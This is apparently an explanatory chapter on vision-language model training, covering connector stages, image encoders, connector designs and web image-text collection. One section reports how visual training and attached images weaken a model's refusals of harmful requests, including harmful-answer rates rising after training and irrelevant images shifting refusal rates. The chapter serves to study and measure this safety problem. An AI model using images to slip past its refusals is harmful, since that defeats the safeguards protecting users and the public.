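# Modality alignment in vision-language model pretraining

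## The parts of a vision-language model and the order in which they are trained

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. It can describe a photograph, read a scanned form or answer a question about a chart. Developers usually take a language model already trained on text and a vision encoder already trained on images, join them with a small module called the connector, and train the combined model on images with text. This process of making image features usable by the language model is called modality alignment. The same training can disturb the language model's learned tendency to decline harmful requests. How it does so depends on which parts of the model change during training.

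### How a language model processes text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model starts by looking up each token of the prompt in a table that holds one vector, called an embedding, for each vocabulary entry. Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) gives typical sizes for a small model: a vocabulary of 200,064 tokens, 32 layers, and vectors of 3,072 numbers. Phi-4-Mini's embedding table therefore holds about 615 million numbers.

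The embeddings then go through the layers in turn. Each layer takes in one vector per token and puts out one vector per token, and on the way each position picks up information from the positions before it, by a mechanism called attention. The vectors that come out of a layer are its hidden states. If $H^0$ stands for the embeddings of a prompt of $T$ tokens, then

$$H^{l} = \mathrm{Layer}_l(H^{l-1})$$

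and every $H^l$ is a grid with $T$ rows. Research on refusals often looks at a single row of that grid, the last one, because the model's answer starts from there.

After the final layer, one more matrix turns each hidden state into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This is next-token prediction. Training uses the same machinery on text whose continuation is already known. Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026), in *Projector Is All You Train*, write the quantity that training tries to make small as

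$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\leq t}),$$

which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers in the network's matrices.

Freezing part of a model means not updating its weights during training. Frozen layers still take part in the computation, and the error signal still passes back through them to the modules being trained. They act as a fixed function to which the rest of the model must adapt.

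### One image, from pixels to answer

*ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes Zyphra's model in enough detail to trace an image through it. Suppose a user sends a 448-by-448-pixel photograph and asks how many chairs it shows.

1. The software resizes the image so that height and width are multiples of 28. This one already fits.
2. The vision encoder cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 32 rows of 32, or 1,024 patches. It returns one feature vector for each. The encoder has attention layers of its own, so the vector for a chair leg also reflects what lies around it.
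3. The connector, a network of two layers, merges each block of two by two neighbouring patches into one vector and gives that vector the same length as the language model's embeddings. Now there are 256 vectors. These are the visual tokens.
4. The language model receives a marker for the start of an image, the 256 visual tokens, a marker for the end, and then the embeddings of the question. From there it predicts the answer one token at a time.

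A larger picture costs more. At the biggest size the Zyphra model accepts, 6.3 megapixels, the same arithmetic gives about 8,000 visual tokens.

The whole path fits in one line, which Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write roughly as

$$p(a \mid x, q) = f_\psi\big(a \mid [\,P_\theta(E_\phi(x))\,;\ \mathrm{emb}(q)\,]\big).$$

Here $E_\phi$ is the encoder, $P_\theta$ the connector and $f_\psi$ the language model. The image is $x$, the question $q$ and the answer $a$, and the semicolon means "followed by". The language model treats the image vectors as if they were token embeddings. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021) was an early example of this design. It kept the language model's weights fixed and could mix images and text in any order. *Flamingo* (2022) instead leaves the text sequence unchanged and feeds in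 image features through extra attention layers between the original layers.

The connector can output any vector, so a visual token need not match a row in the language model's embedding table, as a word's embedding must. When Lee, O'Neill and colleagues attached an encoder to GLM-5.2, a frozen language model with 743 billion parameters, the average visual token entered the model almost at right angles to the average text token. Their cosine similarity was 0.02, where 1 means the same direction. It rose to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by layer 77. The distance between the two kinds of representation is called the modality gap. It also matters for safety, because whether a model refuses an input depends on where that input's representation lies in the model's hidden-state space.

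### The usual order of training

Shapourian and colleagues summarise common practice in four steps: pretraining the vision encoder, aligning the connector to a trained language model, supervised instruction tuning of all components, and reinforcement learning. Many recipes, including theirs, add a long stretch of joint training before the instruction tuning.

| Stage | Vision encoder | Connector | Language model | Tokens in ZAYA1-VL-8B |
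|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder pretraining | Moves | Not yet there | Not yet there | Encoder reused from Qwen2.5-VL |
| Connector stage | Frozen | Moves | Frozen | 230 million |
| Joint training | Usually moves | Moves | Moves | 100 billion |
| Instruction tuning | Moves in some recipes | Moves | Moves | 34 billion |
| Reinforcement learning | Varies | Varies | Varies | Left for later |

The encoder commonly learns by matching images to their captions, before any chat model is involved. In the connector stage, the model trains on captions with everything except the connector frozen. Shapourian and colleagues use this stage only to give the connector a good starting point, and it took less than 0.2% of the tokens in their visual training.

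The language model's weights start to change during joint training. Reports often call this stage "pretraining", which is confusing because the language model has already finished its text pretraining. *GroundingPI* (2026) unfreezes all the weights for this stage, with a peak learning rate (the size of each update step) of $10^{-5}$ for the language model and a tenth of that for the encoder and connector. *GroundAnything* (2026) uses the same order of stages and, during joint training, adds a loss on pure text to the loss on images with text.

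In instruction tuning, the model trains on questions and requests paired with example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and the updates favour the answers that scored well. This stage can be very short. *LoopVL* (2026) lists 16.81 billion tokens for its supervised tuning and 0.006 billion for the reinforcement learning that follows.

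Training recipes differ most in whether they update the encoder. *Byte Language Models* (2026) keeps it frozen throughout, following what it calls the standard recipe of LLaVA, an influential open model from 2023. *V-GIFT* (2026) notes that the newer OneVision-1.5 trains the full model, including the encoder, during instruction tuning. The trend for the language model has been toward training it. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) describe early systems that froze the language model to retain its language skills and later ones that unfroze it because the frozen versions performed worse on visual tasks. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write that most current models update the encoder and language model together, although their own work returns to training only the connector, even during reinforcement learning.

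Phi-4-Multimodal, the image-and-speech version of Phi-4-Mini, adapts the language model while keeping its original weights frozen throughout training. Microsoft trained the connector first, then the connector and encoder together. In the third stage, it added LoRA modules, small extra matrices that run alongside the language model's original ones, and trained them with the encoder and connector on instruction data. In the fourth stage, it froze the encoder and trained on inputs containing several images.

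All of these are late fusion, in which training on images begins after the language model has learned from text alone. Early fusion includes images from the start of pretraining. Shapourian and colleagues think this could integrate images and text more tightly, but that it needs far more image-text data and may make training unstable. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses "early fusion" more narrowly, for models without a separate encoder, and uses "mid-fusion" for models that feed encoder features into a joint backbone.

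### Refusals, and two meanings of "alignment"

Next-token prediction on web text does not specifically train a language model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. Developers add this behaviour later, by training the model on harmful requests paired with refusals or by rewarding the answers that people prefer. In the usual late-fusion recipe, the language model goes through this training on text before it is trained on any images.

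Vision-language models typically inherit their safety from the language model and receive little safety training of their own, according to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026). This is partly because harmful image-text examples are much harder to collect than harmful sentences. A harmful request can also be split across the two inputs. For example, "How do I make the object in this picture?" is harmful only if the picture shows something dangerous. Phi-4-Multimodal is one exception to the pattern, since Microsoft lists model safety among the subjects of its image instruction data.

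The word "alignment" has several meanings in work on vision-language models. In Shapourian and colleagues' table of training stages, "Alignment" is the name of the connector stage. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "safety alignment" to mean training a model to refuse unsafe requests, and *CogVLM* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2023) uses "alignment" alone to mean instruction tuning. A model can be well aligned in the connector-stage sense, and so read an image in detail, but still answer a harmful question about it. The terms "modality alignment" and "safety training" distinguish the connector-stage sense from the safety sense.

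### Changed weights and changed inputs

Suppose a developer freezes the language model throughout visual training, and a user then sends the finished system a prompt with no image. The encoder and connector have no input, so the language model receives only word embeddings and processes them with its original weights. It therefore assigns every next token the same probability as before, so its refusal behavior is also unchanged.

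If the language model's original weights are frozen, its text-only behavior stays the same by construction, so no experiment is needed to show it. Wang and colleagues make this point about CogVLM, which adds new weights for image positions and freezes all the old ones. Meta (2024) gave it as the reason for freezing the language-model parameters while training the image adapter of Llama 3.2 Vision, since developers could then replace the old text-only model with the new one. The guarantee holds only if the prompt format stays the same and any added module is inactive when no image is present. It does not cover a text question that comes after an image in the same conversation, because the visual tokens are still in the sequence.

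How the language model will behave when given an image remains an open question. Its safety training did not include visual tokens, and these can change its behaviour even when its weights stay the same. In a harmless case, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues trained their connector on examples in which the space for the model's reasoning was empty, and the frozen language model then largely stopped reasoning when shown an image. The training had changed only about 50 million parameters, all of them outside the language model. Reinforcement learning on the connector restored the reasoning.

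Refusals can shift in the same way. Zhang and colleagues gave models harmful requests in two versions, one with text alone and one with text and an image. Two other models judged that the intent was the same in at least 97% of the pairs. The 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision refused 76% of the text versions and 49% of those with an image. Its weights were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the input.

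Once training changes the language model's weights, its behavior on text is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. When Wang and colleagues trained a language model directly on web image-text pairs, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in text, fell within 2,500 steps to 24.9, about the 25 expected from guessing among four options. A model can also become less safe while keeping its language abilities. Lee, Kim and colleagues put a safety-trained chat model, LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, through visual training on data filtered to remove unsafe material. The share of harmful text requests that it answered harmfully rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, while its performance on ordinary language tasks stayed about the same. Changing the weights doesn't inevitably make a model lose its refusals, but someone has to measure whether it has.

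The two effects can be written as a sum. Let $u$ be the unsafe-response rate on a fixed set of harmful requests, $\psi_0$ the language model's weights before visual training and $\psi_1$ the weights after it. Then

$$u(\psi_1, \text{image}) - u(\psi_0, \text{text}) = \underbrace{u(\psi_1, \text{text}) - u(\psi_0, \text{text})}_{\text{changed weights}} + \underbrace{u(\psi_1, \text{image}) - u(\psi_1, \text{text})}_{\text{changed inputs}}.$$

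The changed-weights term is zero if the language model is frozen. Measuring this term requires comparing the original and finished language models on plain text, while measuring the changed-inputs term requires only the finished model, with and without the image. The two terms are not completely separate, since joint training can also widen or narrow the gap between text and image. The sum holds only if the requests match, so results from a text benchmark and an unrelated image benchmark cannot simply be subtracted.

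Matching the requests does not control for the presence of an image. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found that attaching an image that carried no information about the request could shift refusal rates on borderline requests by 23 to 51 percentage points. The shift persisted when the prompt told the model to disregard the image, though some of the models tested were unaffected.

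## Choosing the vision encoder and the connector

A developer who freezes the language model can still control what it receives from an image by choosing the encoder and connector. The encoder determines which details of the image are preserved, and the connector determines how many vectors carry them and where those vectors lie in the language model's embedding space. Most teams reuse an existing encoder. *Vision Encoders in Vision-Language Models* (Xiao, 2025) surveyed more than 70 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that encoders of 300 to 600 million parameters still dominated, although language models had grown to hundreds of billions of parameters.

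### How contrastive encoders learn

OpenAI's CLIP set the pattern for these encoders. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each encoder puts out one vector per input, and the training task is to work out which text in a batch belongs to which image. Let $x_i$ be the vector for image $i$ and $y_j$ the vector for text $j$, both scaled to length 1, so that $x_i \cdot y_j$ is their cosine similarity. With $N$ pairs in the batch and a learned scale $\tau$, the loss is

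$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\tau x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{\tau x_i\cdot y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{\tau x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{\tau x_j\cdot y_i}}\right].$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability of picking the correct text for an image, and the right-hand fraction is the probability of picking the correct image for a text.

Take a batch of three photographs with their captions, and suppose the encoders give these values of $\tau x_i \cdot y_j$:

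| | "a dog" | "a bicycle" | "a bowl of soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Bicycle photo | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Soup photo | 1 | 2 | 3 |

For the dog photo, the right caption gets probability $e^5/(e^5+e^3+e^1) = 0.87$, which adds 0.14 to the sum. The soup photo's caption gets only 0.67, which adds 0.41. Down the columns, the bicycle caption is matched to its own photo with a probability of only 0.67, because it also fits the dog photo fairly well. The average over all six choices is 0.24, compared with $\log 3 = 1.10$ for an encoder that scored every pairing alike. Training then adjusts both networks to raise the numbers on the diagonal and lower the rest. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step involved about a billion pairings, of which 32,768 were correct.

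Radford and colleagues had first tried to make the model predict the words of each caption, but this was slow. A transformer with 63 million parameters learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, at a third of the speed of a simpler model that predicted the caption's words without their order. Replacing word prediction with matching images with captions made the simpler model another four times as efficient. They attributed the difficulty of predicting captions to the great variety of things people write beside pictures.

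Google's SigLIP changes the loss and keeps the matching task. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treat each of the $N^2$ pairings as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SigLIP}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}(\tau\, x_i\cdot y_j + b)\big).$$

Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, $b$ is a learned offset, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one. With $b=-3$, the true dog pair above has a score of 2 and a probability of 0.88, while the true soup pair has a score of 0 and a probability of 0.5. The loss for the whole batch is 0.94. Adding a fourth pair changes every fraction in CLIP's loss, because each denominator gains a term, but leaves the nine existing terms in SigLIP's loss unchanged. SigLIP's loss can therefore be computed on one part of the batch at a time, which makes very large batches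 practical. Zhai and colleagues tried batches of up to a million pairs but found little further benefit beyond about 32,000.

Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report in *SigLIP 2* that their encoders outperform SigLIP at every model size, including when they supply features to a vision-language model. Their recipe keeps SigLIP's sigmoid loss and adds several others. A small text decoder learns to caption the image, predict a region's coordinates from its description, and describe a region from its coordinates. Later in training, the encoder must also produce the same features from part of an image as from the whole, and predict the features of hidden patches. The added losses act on individual regions and patches, whereas image-text matching alone scores only one vector for the whole image. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL uses a SigLIP 2 encoder.

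### Matching captions and generating text

A vision-language model uses CLIP's image encoder differently from how CLIP trained it. It drops the text encoder and the single summary vector that the loss scored, and uses the patch vectors, which the loss shaped only indirectly. CLIP's matching task can also be solved with little detail. If a batch holds one photograph of a kitchen, the encoder can match it to its caption by encoding little more than "kitchen". Encoding that there are four chairs would not improve the match, though a user may well ask about them. Jiang (2026), in *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models*, calls the mismatch a "semantic-interface gap" and says the features may well contain the meaning, but in a form that a text generator cannot use well.

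There is evidence that CLIP's image encoder often records spatial relations and fine detail, even though CLIP does badly on tests of them. Li, Koh and Du, in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, found that generative vision-language models with the same encoder do significantly better on many of these tests. So the encoder had kept information that CLIP's matching step did not extract. This weakens the case against contrastive encoders, though it leaves open whether another kind of training would make the information easier to use.

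In *Let ViT Speak*, Fang, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained an image encoder, GenLIP, to predict captions. GenLIP is a single transformer that takes in the image patches followed by the caption. Every patch can attend to every other patch, while each caption token attends only to the patches and to earlier caption tokens. The loss is the ordinary next-token loss, computed only on the caption. The first training stage made eight passes over a billion captioned web images at 224 by 224 pixels. The second used 39 million images with long captions, at their native proportions. After training, they discarded the text parts and kept the rest of the network as an image encoder.

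Unlike contrastive training, this design tended to pack the image's content into the first patch vector and neglect the others, because the caption tokens could get everything from a few patches. This made the encoder useless to a model that needs all the patch vectors. Fang and colleagues added a gate to each attention layer that scales the layer's output by a learned factor between 0 and 1. A classifier on top of the finished encoder got 76.2% of ImageNet right without the gates and at least 83% with them.

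To test how well encoders suit a language model, they attached each encoder through a projector and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. They ran the test once with only the projector trained and once with the language model trained as well. Encoders from generative training tended to give lower perplexity. This result is weak support on its own, because GenLIP's training directly reduces next-token loss. Scores on questions about images are a more independent check.

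For that check, Fang and colleagues froze each encoder, fine-tuned a language model of 1.5 billion parameters on three million instruction examples, and averaged 14 benchmarks:

| Encoder parameters | SigLIP 2 | GenLIP after first stage | GenLIP after second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 58.7 | 55.2 | 61.5 |
| 0.4 billion | 60.6 | 58.9 | 62.6 |
| 1.1 billion | 61.5 | 60.0 | 65.2 |

GenLIP outperformed SigLIP 2 with a fifth as many training samples (8 billion against 40 billion). Its lead was largest on documents and charts. At the largest model size, it scored 57.0 on questions about scanned documents, against 47.6 for SigLIP 2. But GenLIP trailed SigLIP 2 at every size until the second training stage, so the longer captions and larger images account for a good part of the result. A fairer test of the objective alone trained three methods on the same two billion samples. Plain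 SigLIP averaged 54.4, OpenVision 2 (an encoder trained through a separate caption decoder) 55.9, and GenLIP 57.2, although only GenLIP had no extra training at high resolution. The objective improved the average in that comparison, but by less than three points. *OpenVision 2* (2026) reports results closer to a tie with SigLIP 2 inside LLaVA-1.5, with 59.4 against 59.1 on reading text in photographs and 335 against 350 on a broader reading test.

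Contrastive encoders keep a clear lead at matching images with text, the task they were trained for. Without further training, SigLIP 2 ranked the correct caption for a photograph first 95.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for a GenLIP encoder of the same size. SigLIP 2 also led by almost six points on ImageNet.

Generating text can discard detail too. Jiang started from CLIP's encoder and continued training it on chest X-rays by having a frozen language model write the radiologist's report from the encoder's features. Reports leave out most of what is in a scan. On SLAKE, a medical question set that covers many parts of the body, accuracy with a three-billion-parameter language model fell from 83.98% with the original CLIP encoder to 76.12%. Jiang then added a penalty that held the similarities between patches close to their original values:

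$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LRD}} = \frac{1}{P(P-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\big(S^{ij}_\theta - S^{ij}_0\big)^2,$$

where $P$ is the number of patches and $S^{ij}$ the cosine similarity of patches $i$ and $j$, after training and before. Accuracy came back to 80.08%. On VQA-RAD, a set made up of radiology questions, the same encoder improved on CLIP by more than ten points. The X-ray collection was small and narrow, and further matching on the same X-rays did even worse on SLAKE, at 74.14%, so the fall owes at least as much to the data as to the objective.

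### Linear layers and two-layer networks

LLaVA-1.5, the 2023 successor to LLaVA, is a convenient example for explaining connectors. It cuts 336×336-pixel images into 14×14-pixel patches, giving $336/14 = 24$ patches along each side and $24^2 = 576$ in all. Its CLIP encoder returns 1,024 numbers for each patch, forming a matrix $H$ with 576 rows and 1,024 columns. The language model in the seven-billion-parameter version takes vectors of 4,096 numbers.

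The simplest way across is one matrix and an offset:

$$Z = HW + b, \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{1024\times 4096}.$$

The layer has 4.2 million parameters. It keeps a separate vector for each of the 576 patches and preserves their order. As long as the rows of $W$ are linearly independent, no information is lost, because the patch features can be recovered from the output. However, the visual tokens fill at most 1,024 of the 4,096 available dimensions, and the layer can rotate, stretch and shift the encoder's features but cannot transform them nonlinearly. If no linear map can separate two kinds of image, the language model's own layers have to separate them. The first LLaVA used this connector.

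LLaVA-1.5 puts a second matrix after it, with a nonlinear function $g$ in between that damps negative values:

$$Z = g(HW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2.$$

The first matrix is 1,024 by 4,096 and the second is 4,096 by 4,096. With the offsets, this two-layer network, or MLP, has 20,979,712 parameters. It still processes each patch separately, as Lee and colleagues specify for their own connector, so it can't compare patches. Any counting of the chairs in an image, for example, has to happen in the encoder or the language model.

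The MLP requires very little computation. A network performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each vector it processes, so the connector uses about 24 billion operations per image. Passing the resulting 576 visual tokens through the language model's seven billion parameters takes about eight trillion. The computation a connector adds therefore depends mostly on how many vectors it outputs, and the remaining designs all reduce that number or keep the vectors out of the language model's sequence.

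### Merging neighbouring patches

Patch merging, which the Zyphra model also uses, joins each block of two by two patches end to end before the MLP. In the LLaVA-1.5 example the grid shrinks from 24 by 24 to 12 by 12, which leaves 144 visual tokens. Each merged vector has $4 \times 1{,}024 = 4{,}096$ numbers:

$$Z_k = g\big([\,h_{k1};\,h_{k2};\,h_{k3};\,h_{k4}\,]\,W_1 + b_1\big)W_2 + b_2.$$

Both matrices are now 4,096 by 4,096, which raises the parameter count to 33.6 million. The language model's computation falls from eight trillion operations to two trillion, and each attention layer makes one-sixteenth as many patch-to-patch comparisons.

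At these widths, the merged vector is exactly as long as the language model's embeddings, so merging does not force the connector to discard information. If the language model were half as wide, the connector would have to compress the four patches into half as many numbers. Concatenating the patches also preserves their positions, which averaging would not. However, each visual token now represents a square of 28 by 28 pixels, and if that square contains several small letters, the language model has to extract them all from a single vector.

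### Query-based resampling

A resampler fixes the number of visual tokens in advance, whatever the size of the image. It has $M$ learned vectors called queries, the same for every image, which collect information from the patches by attention:

$$R = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(QW_Q)(HW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)HW_V.$$

$Q$ holds the queries, one per row, and $d_h$ is the width of the query and key vectors. Each row of the softmax contains weights over the patches that sum to one, so each output is a weighted average of patch features. $R$ has $M$ rows regardless of the number of patches.

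BLIP-2 (2023) uses a connector called the Q-Former, a small transformer of about 188 million parameters that includes this operation. The queries also attend to one another, so they can divide the image between them. There are 32 queries, each 768 numbers wide, and a final linear layer brings them to the language model's width. Applied to LLaVA-1.5's patches, the Q-Former would turn 589,824 numbers into 24,576, a reduction by a factor of 24. Before attaching the language model, BLIP-2 trains the Q-Former on image-text matching and captioning so that the queries learn to pick out what the text mentions.

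Flamingo's resampler is similar but has 64 queries, and in each layer every query attends to all the queries as well as to the patches. It outputs a fixed number of tokens, which is useful for video, where patches from many frames would otherwise fill the sequence.

Resampling keeps the number of visual tokens small and fixed, but each output vector no longer corresponds to a single place in the image. More seriously, both designs select visual information before the model processes the user's question. The queries favour information that helped with captions in training, which rarely includes details such as a serial number in the corner of a photograph. The queries also need more training than an MLP, which preserves every patch and its position from the start.

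### Cross-attention inside the language model

In Flamingo's extra attention layers, the text positions collect information from the resampled vectors. If $X$ holds the hidden states of the text, an inserted layer computes

$$X' = X + \tanh(\alpha)\;\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW_Q)(HW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)HW_VW_O,$$

where $H$ can be the full set of patches or the resampled one. The number $\alpha$ starts at zero, and since $\tanh(0)=0$, the model begins training with exactly the language model's old behaviour. In Flamingo, a feed-forward network with a gate of its own follows each of these layers.

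The image vectors don't take up places in the text sequence. With all 576 patches as input, each inserted cross-attention layer can attend to every patch. The language model's own layers don't process the patches, which saves computation but also means they don't refine them, whereas in the designs above the visual tokens go through the whole stack along with the words. This design also adds more new weights. With a text width of 4,096 and an image width of 1,024, the attention in one inserted layer needs about 42 million parameters. Inserting a layer after every fourth layer of a 32-layer model adds about 336 million, before counting any feed-forward networks.

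The table puts the designs on the LLaVA-1.5 example.

| Connector | Image vectors in the text sequence | New parameters | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 576 | 4.2 million | Cannot bend the feature space |
| Two-layer MLP | 576 | 21 million | Long sequences |
| 2×2 merging and MLP | 144 | 34 million | Coarser detail |
| Q-Former | 32 | About 190 million | Selection before the question |
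| Cross-attention in 8 layers | 0 | 336 million or more | Many new weights in the language model |

A vision-language model can also work without a connector. Irmiger, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Language Alignment in Unified LLMs with 24 Text Tokens per Image*, used a separate network to turn each image into a series of codes from a fixed list, and added a row for each code to the language model's embedding table. The model can then predict images as well as text, and can learn from images without captions. This approach needs far longer sequences. Their first stage turned 13.2 million images into 54 billion tokens, or about 4,100 per image. The language model also needs heavy training, and its scores on text benchmarks fell sharply at the start of that training before levelling off.

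### Tying visual tokens to the vocabulary

An MLP can put a visual token anywhere in the embedding space. In *LangBridge*, Liao, Niu and colleagues (2025) compared visual tokens with word embeddings at several points in training to see where the tokens end up. Early on, the nearest words to a patch from a picture of apples were "numerous" and "Arts". By the end they were "five" and "Green Apple". This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' near-perpendicular averages for GLM-5.2, since the closest of thousands of words may still not be close to the token. However, Liao and colleagues give only a few examples, which they picked for illustration.

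Some connectors build the tie in. *AlignVLM* (2025) has the connector produce a weight for each entry in the vocabulary, applies a softmax so that the weights are positive and sum to one, and uses the weighted average of the word embeddings as the visual token. Every visual token then lies somewhere between existing words, in a region for which text training has prepared the language model. LangBridge has the same structure:

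$$p = W\,\mathrm{MLP}(v), \qquad z = \sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i\, e_i.$$

Here $v$ is a patch vector, $e_i$ is the embedding of word $i$, and $T$ is the number of words. To keep $W$ manageable, Liao and colleagues used 19,200 common tokens that the Llama and Qwen vocabularies share. They describe $p$ as a probability distribution, but their printed formula has no step to make it one. Positive weights that sum to one would keep $z$ within the convex hull of the word embeddings. Without that constraint, $z$ can be any vector in the 4,096-dimensional space, because 19,200 embeddings are more than enough to span it.

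LangBridge performs about as well as an MLP. On Llama 3 8B, it scored 64.0 against the MLP's 63.2 on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, and 78.0 against 78.6 on science questions. Its main advantage is that it can be reused. Because the weights $p$ refer to words, a connector trained with one language model can serve another that shares those words, even if the second model's vectors have a different length. Liao and colleagues trained a connector with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model and moved it directly into Llama 3 8B, where it beat that model's own MLP on five of seven benchmarks. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was slightly behind on four of the seven.

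Reusing a connector saves only a little training, however, because the connector stage it skips is already short. The new language model still needs instruction tuning with images.

### Replacing the encoder with a small vision-language model

In the usual design, the early layers of the language model do part of the work of bringing image features closer to text. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Pre-Alignment for VLMs*, argue that this takes those layers away from their original job and contributes to the loss of text skills in visual training. Their remedy is to do the work beforehand in a small model. The image goes through an ordinary encoder, a first connector and the layers of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model. The hidden states that come out of its last layer go through a second connector into the large language model:

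$$\text{image} \to \text{encoder} \to \text{connector} \to \text{small language model} \to \text{connector} \to \text{large language model}.$$

They compared this with a standard design that had the same encoder, training data and large language model. Both went through a connector stage on 558,000 captioned images and then full training on a million instruction examples, with LoRA modules for the 32-billion-parameter language model. Their design raised the average score on eight image benchmarks from 51.2 to 53.1 with a four-billion-parameter language model and from 58.1 to 61.1 with the 32-billion-parameter one. They also measured the modality gap inside the language model with the Modality Integration Rate (MIR), which accounts for both the centre and the spread of the image and text representations. The gap was smaller in most layers with their design.

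The effect on text was bigger. The four-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged 67.9 on three text benchmarks before any visual training, 45.1 after standard visual training, and 52.6 after training with the small model in front. Adding the small model therefore reduced the loss from 22.8 points to 15.3, or by 32.9%. At 32 billion parameters it reduced the loss by 21.6%, so most of the loss remained at both sizes. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 fell from 84.8 to 36.4 with standard training and to 54.2 with the small model in front.

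Extra parameters alone don't explain the gain. When Yu and colleagues used a wide MLP with the same number of parameters, the average over all 11 benchmarks dropped from 49.6 to 34.1. When they trained the encoder inside the small model and then removed the small model's language layers, the average was 50.3, compared with 53.0 for the full design. The small model did not need to be good at processing images beforehand, since the average was 53.1 with untrained connectors. It did need its language training, because the average fell to 38.7 when its language layers had random weights.

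Fang and colleagues found almost the opposite when they started a single-transformer encoder from the same 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3. It averaged 54.8, compared with 56.0 for the same network started from random weights. They suggest that a network that can already predict captions from language patterns has less need to use the image. Yu and colleagues put a trained vision encoder first and used fewer than two million training examples, compared with a billion in Fang and colleagues' experiment. These differences are probably enough to explain the conflicting results, although nobody has tested the two set-ups side by side.

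In one ablation, the version with random language layers scored higher on text than the default design, at 57.5 against 52.6, while its image scores collapsed. Text scores therefore need careful interpretation, because a language model can keep its old skills simply by learning little from the images. The full design is more convincing because it improved both text and image scores.

The small model adds 17% to the parameters of the four-billion version and slows its generation by 6%. For the 32-billion version, both figures are 2%. Giving the small model the user's question along with the image raised the average further, to 55.2, but the features then suit only that question. Yu and colleagues left this out of the default design because users change the subject mid-conversation. If visual training disturbs the language model less, the model might also keep more of its ability to refuse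 harmful requests, but the text benchmarks here cover mathematics and general knowledge and don't test refusals.

### Which combination to use

SigLIP 2 is a sensible default encoder because it is available ready-made, works in many languages and does well on most tasks. A bigger encoder is usually not the best use of a budget. Xiao reports that the 400-million-parameter SigLIP 2 beats the 5.9-billion-parameter InternViT on most vision-language benchmarks, and that the choice of encoder matters most for documents, spatial questions and fine distinctions. GenLIP's results make it worth trying for a model that will mainly read forms and charts, but training such an encoder from scratch requires a very large supply of good captions. DINOv2, which learned from images without any text, is stronger on counting and depth but weaker on reading. Some models run it alongside a contrastive encoder,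 which requires enough compute for both.

A two-layer MLP takes little compute and keeps every patch, and there are few reasons to prefer a single linear layer. Once images are large enough for visual tokens to account for most of the compute at inference, the natural next step is to merge each two-by-two block of tokens, then test whether the model can still read small print. Resampling suits long video and strict limits on sequence length. Cross-attention suits developers who want to add vision to a deployed language model without changing its weights and are willing to train several hundred million new ones. The vocabulary-based connectors are mainly for teams that change language models often. Deep Pre-Alignment is worth considering when the language model's weights will change anyway and its text skills matter, particularly at larger sizes, where the overhead is about 2%.

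## Gathering and filtering image-text pairs from the web

Encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP need hundreds of millions of image-text pairs or more. That is too many to caption by hand, so developers collect images from the web and use whatever text they find beside them. These pairs are called weakly labelled because no one has checked that the text describes the image. Developers often reuse the same corpora to train the connector and the language model, so a fault in the data can affect several stages of training.

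### From web pages to pairs

LAION-5B is a public corpus of 5.85 billion image-text pairs from the non-profit LAION. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (*LAION-5B*, 2022) built it from Common Crawl, a public web archive whose roughly monthly snapshots each cover about three billion pages.

1. Software goes through the code of each page and extracts every image address that comes with alt-text. Website owners write alt-text for cases where the image can't be displayed, and screen readers read it out to blind users.
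2. A language detector sorts the texts into English, other languages and undetermined. The undetermined ones are mostly short names of products and places.
3. About 300 small rented machines download the images. Each gets through 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes, so 50 billion links would take roughly four to six months.
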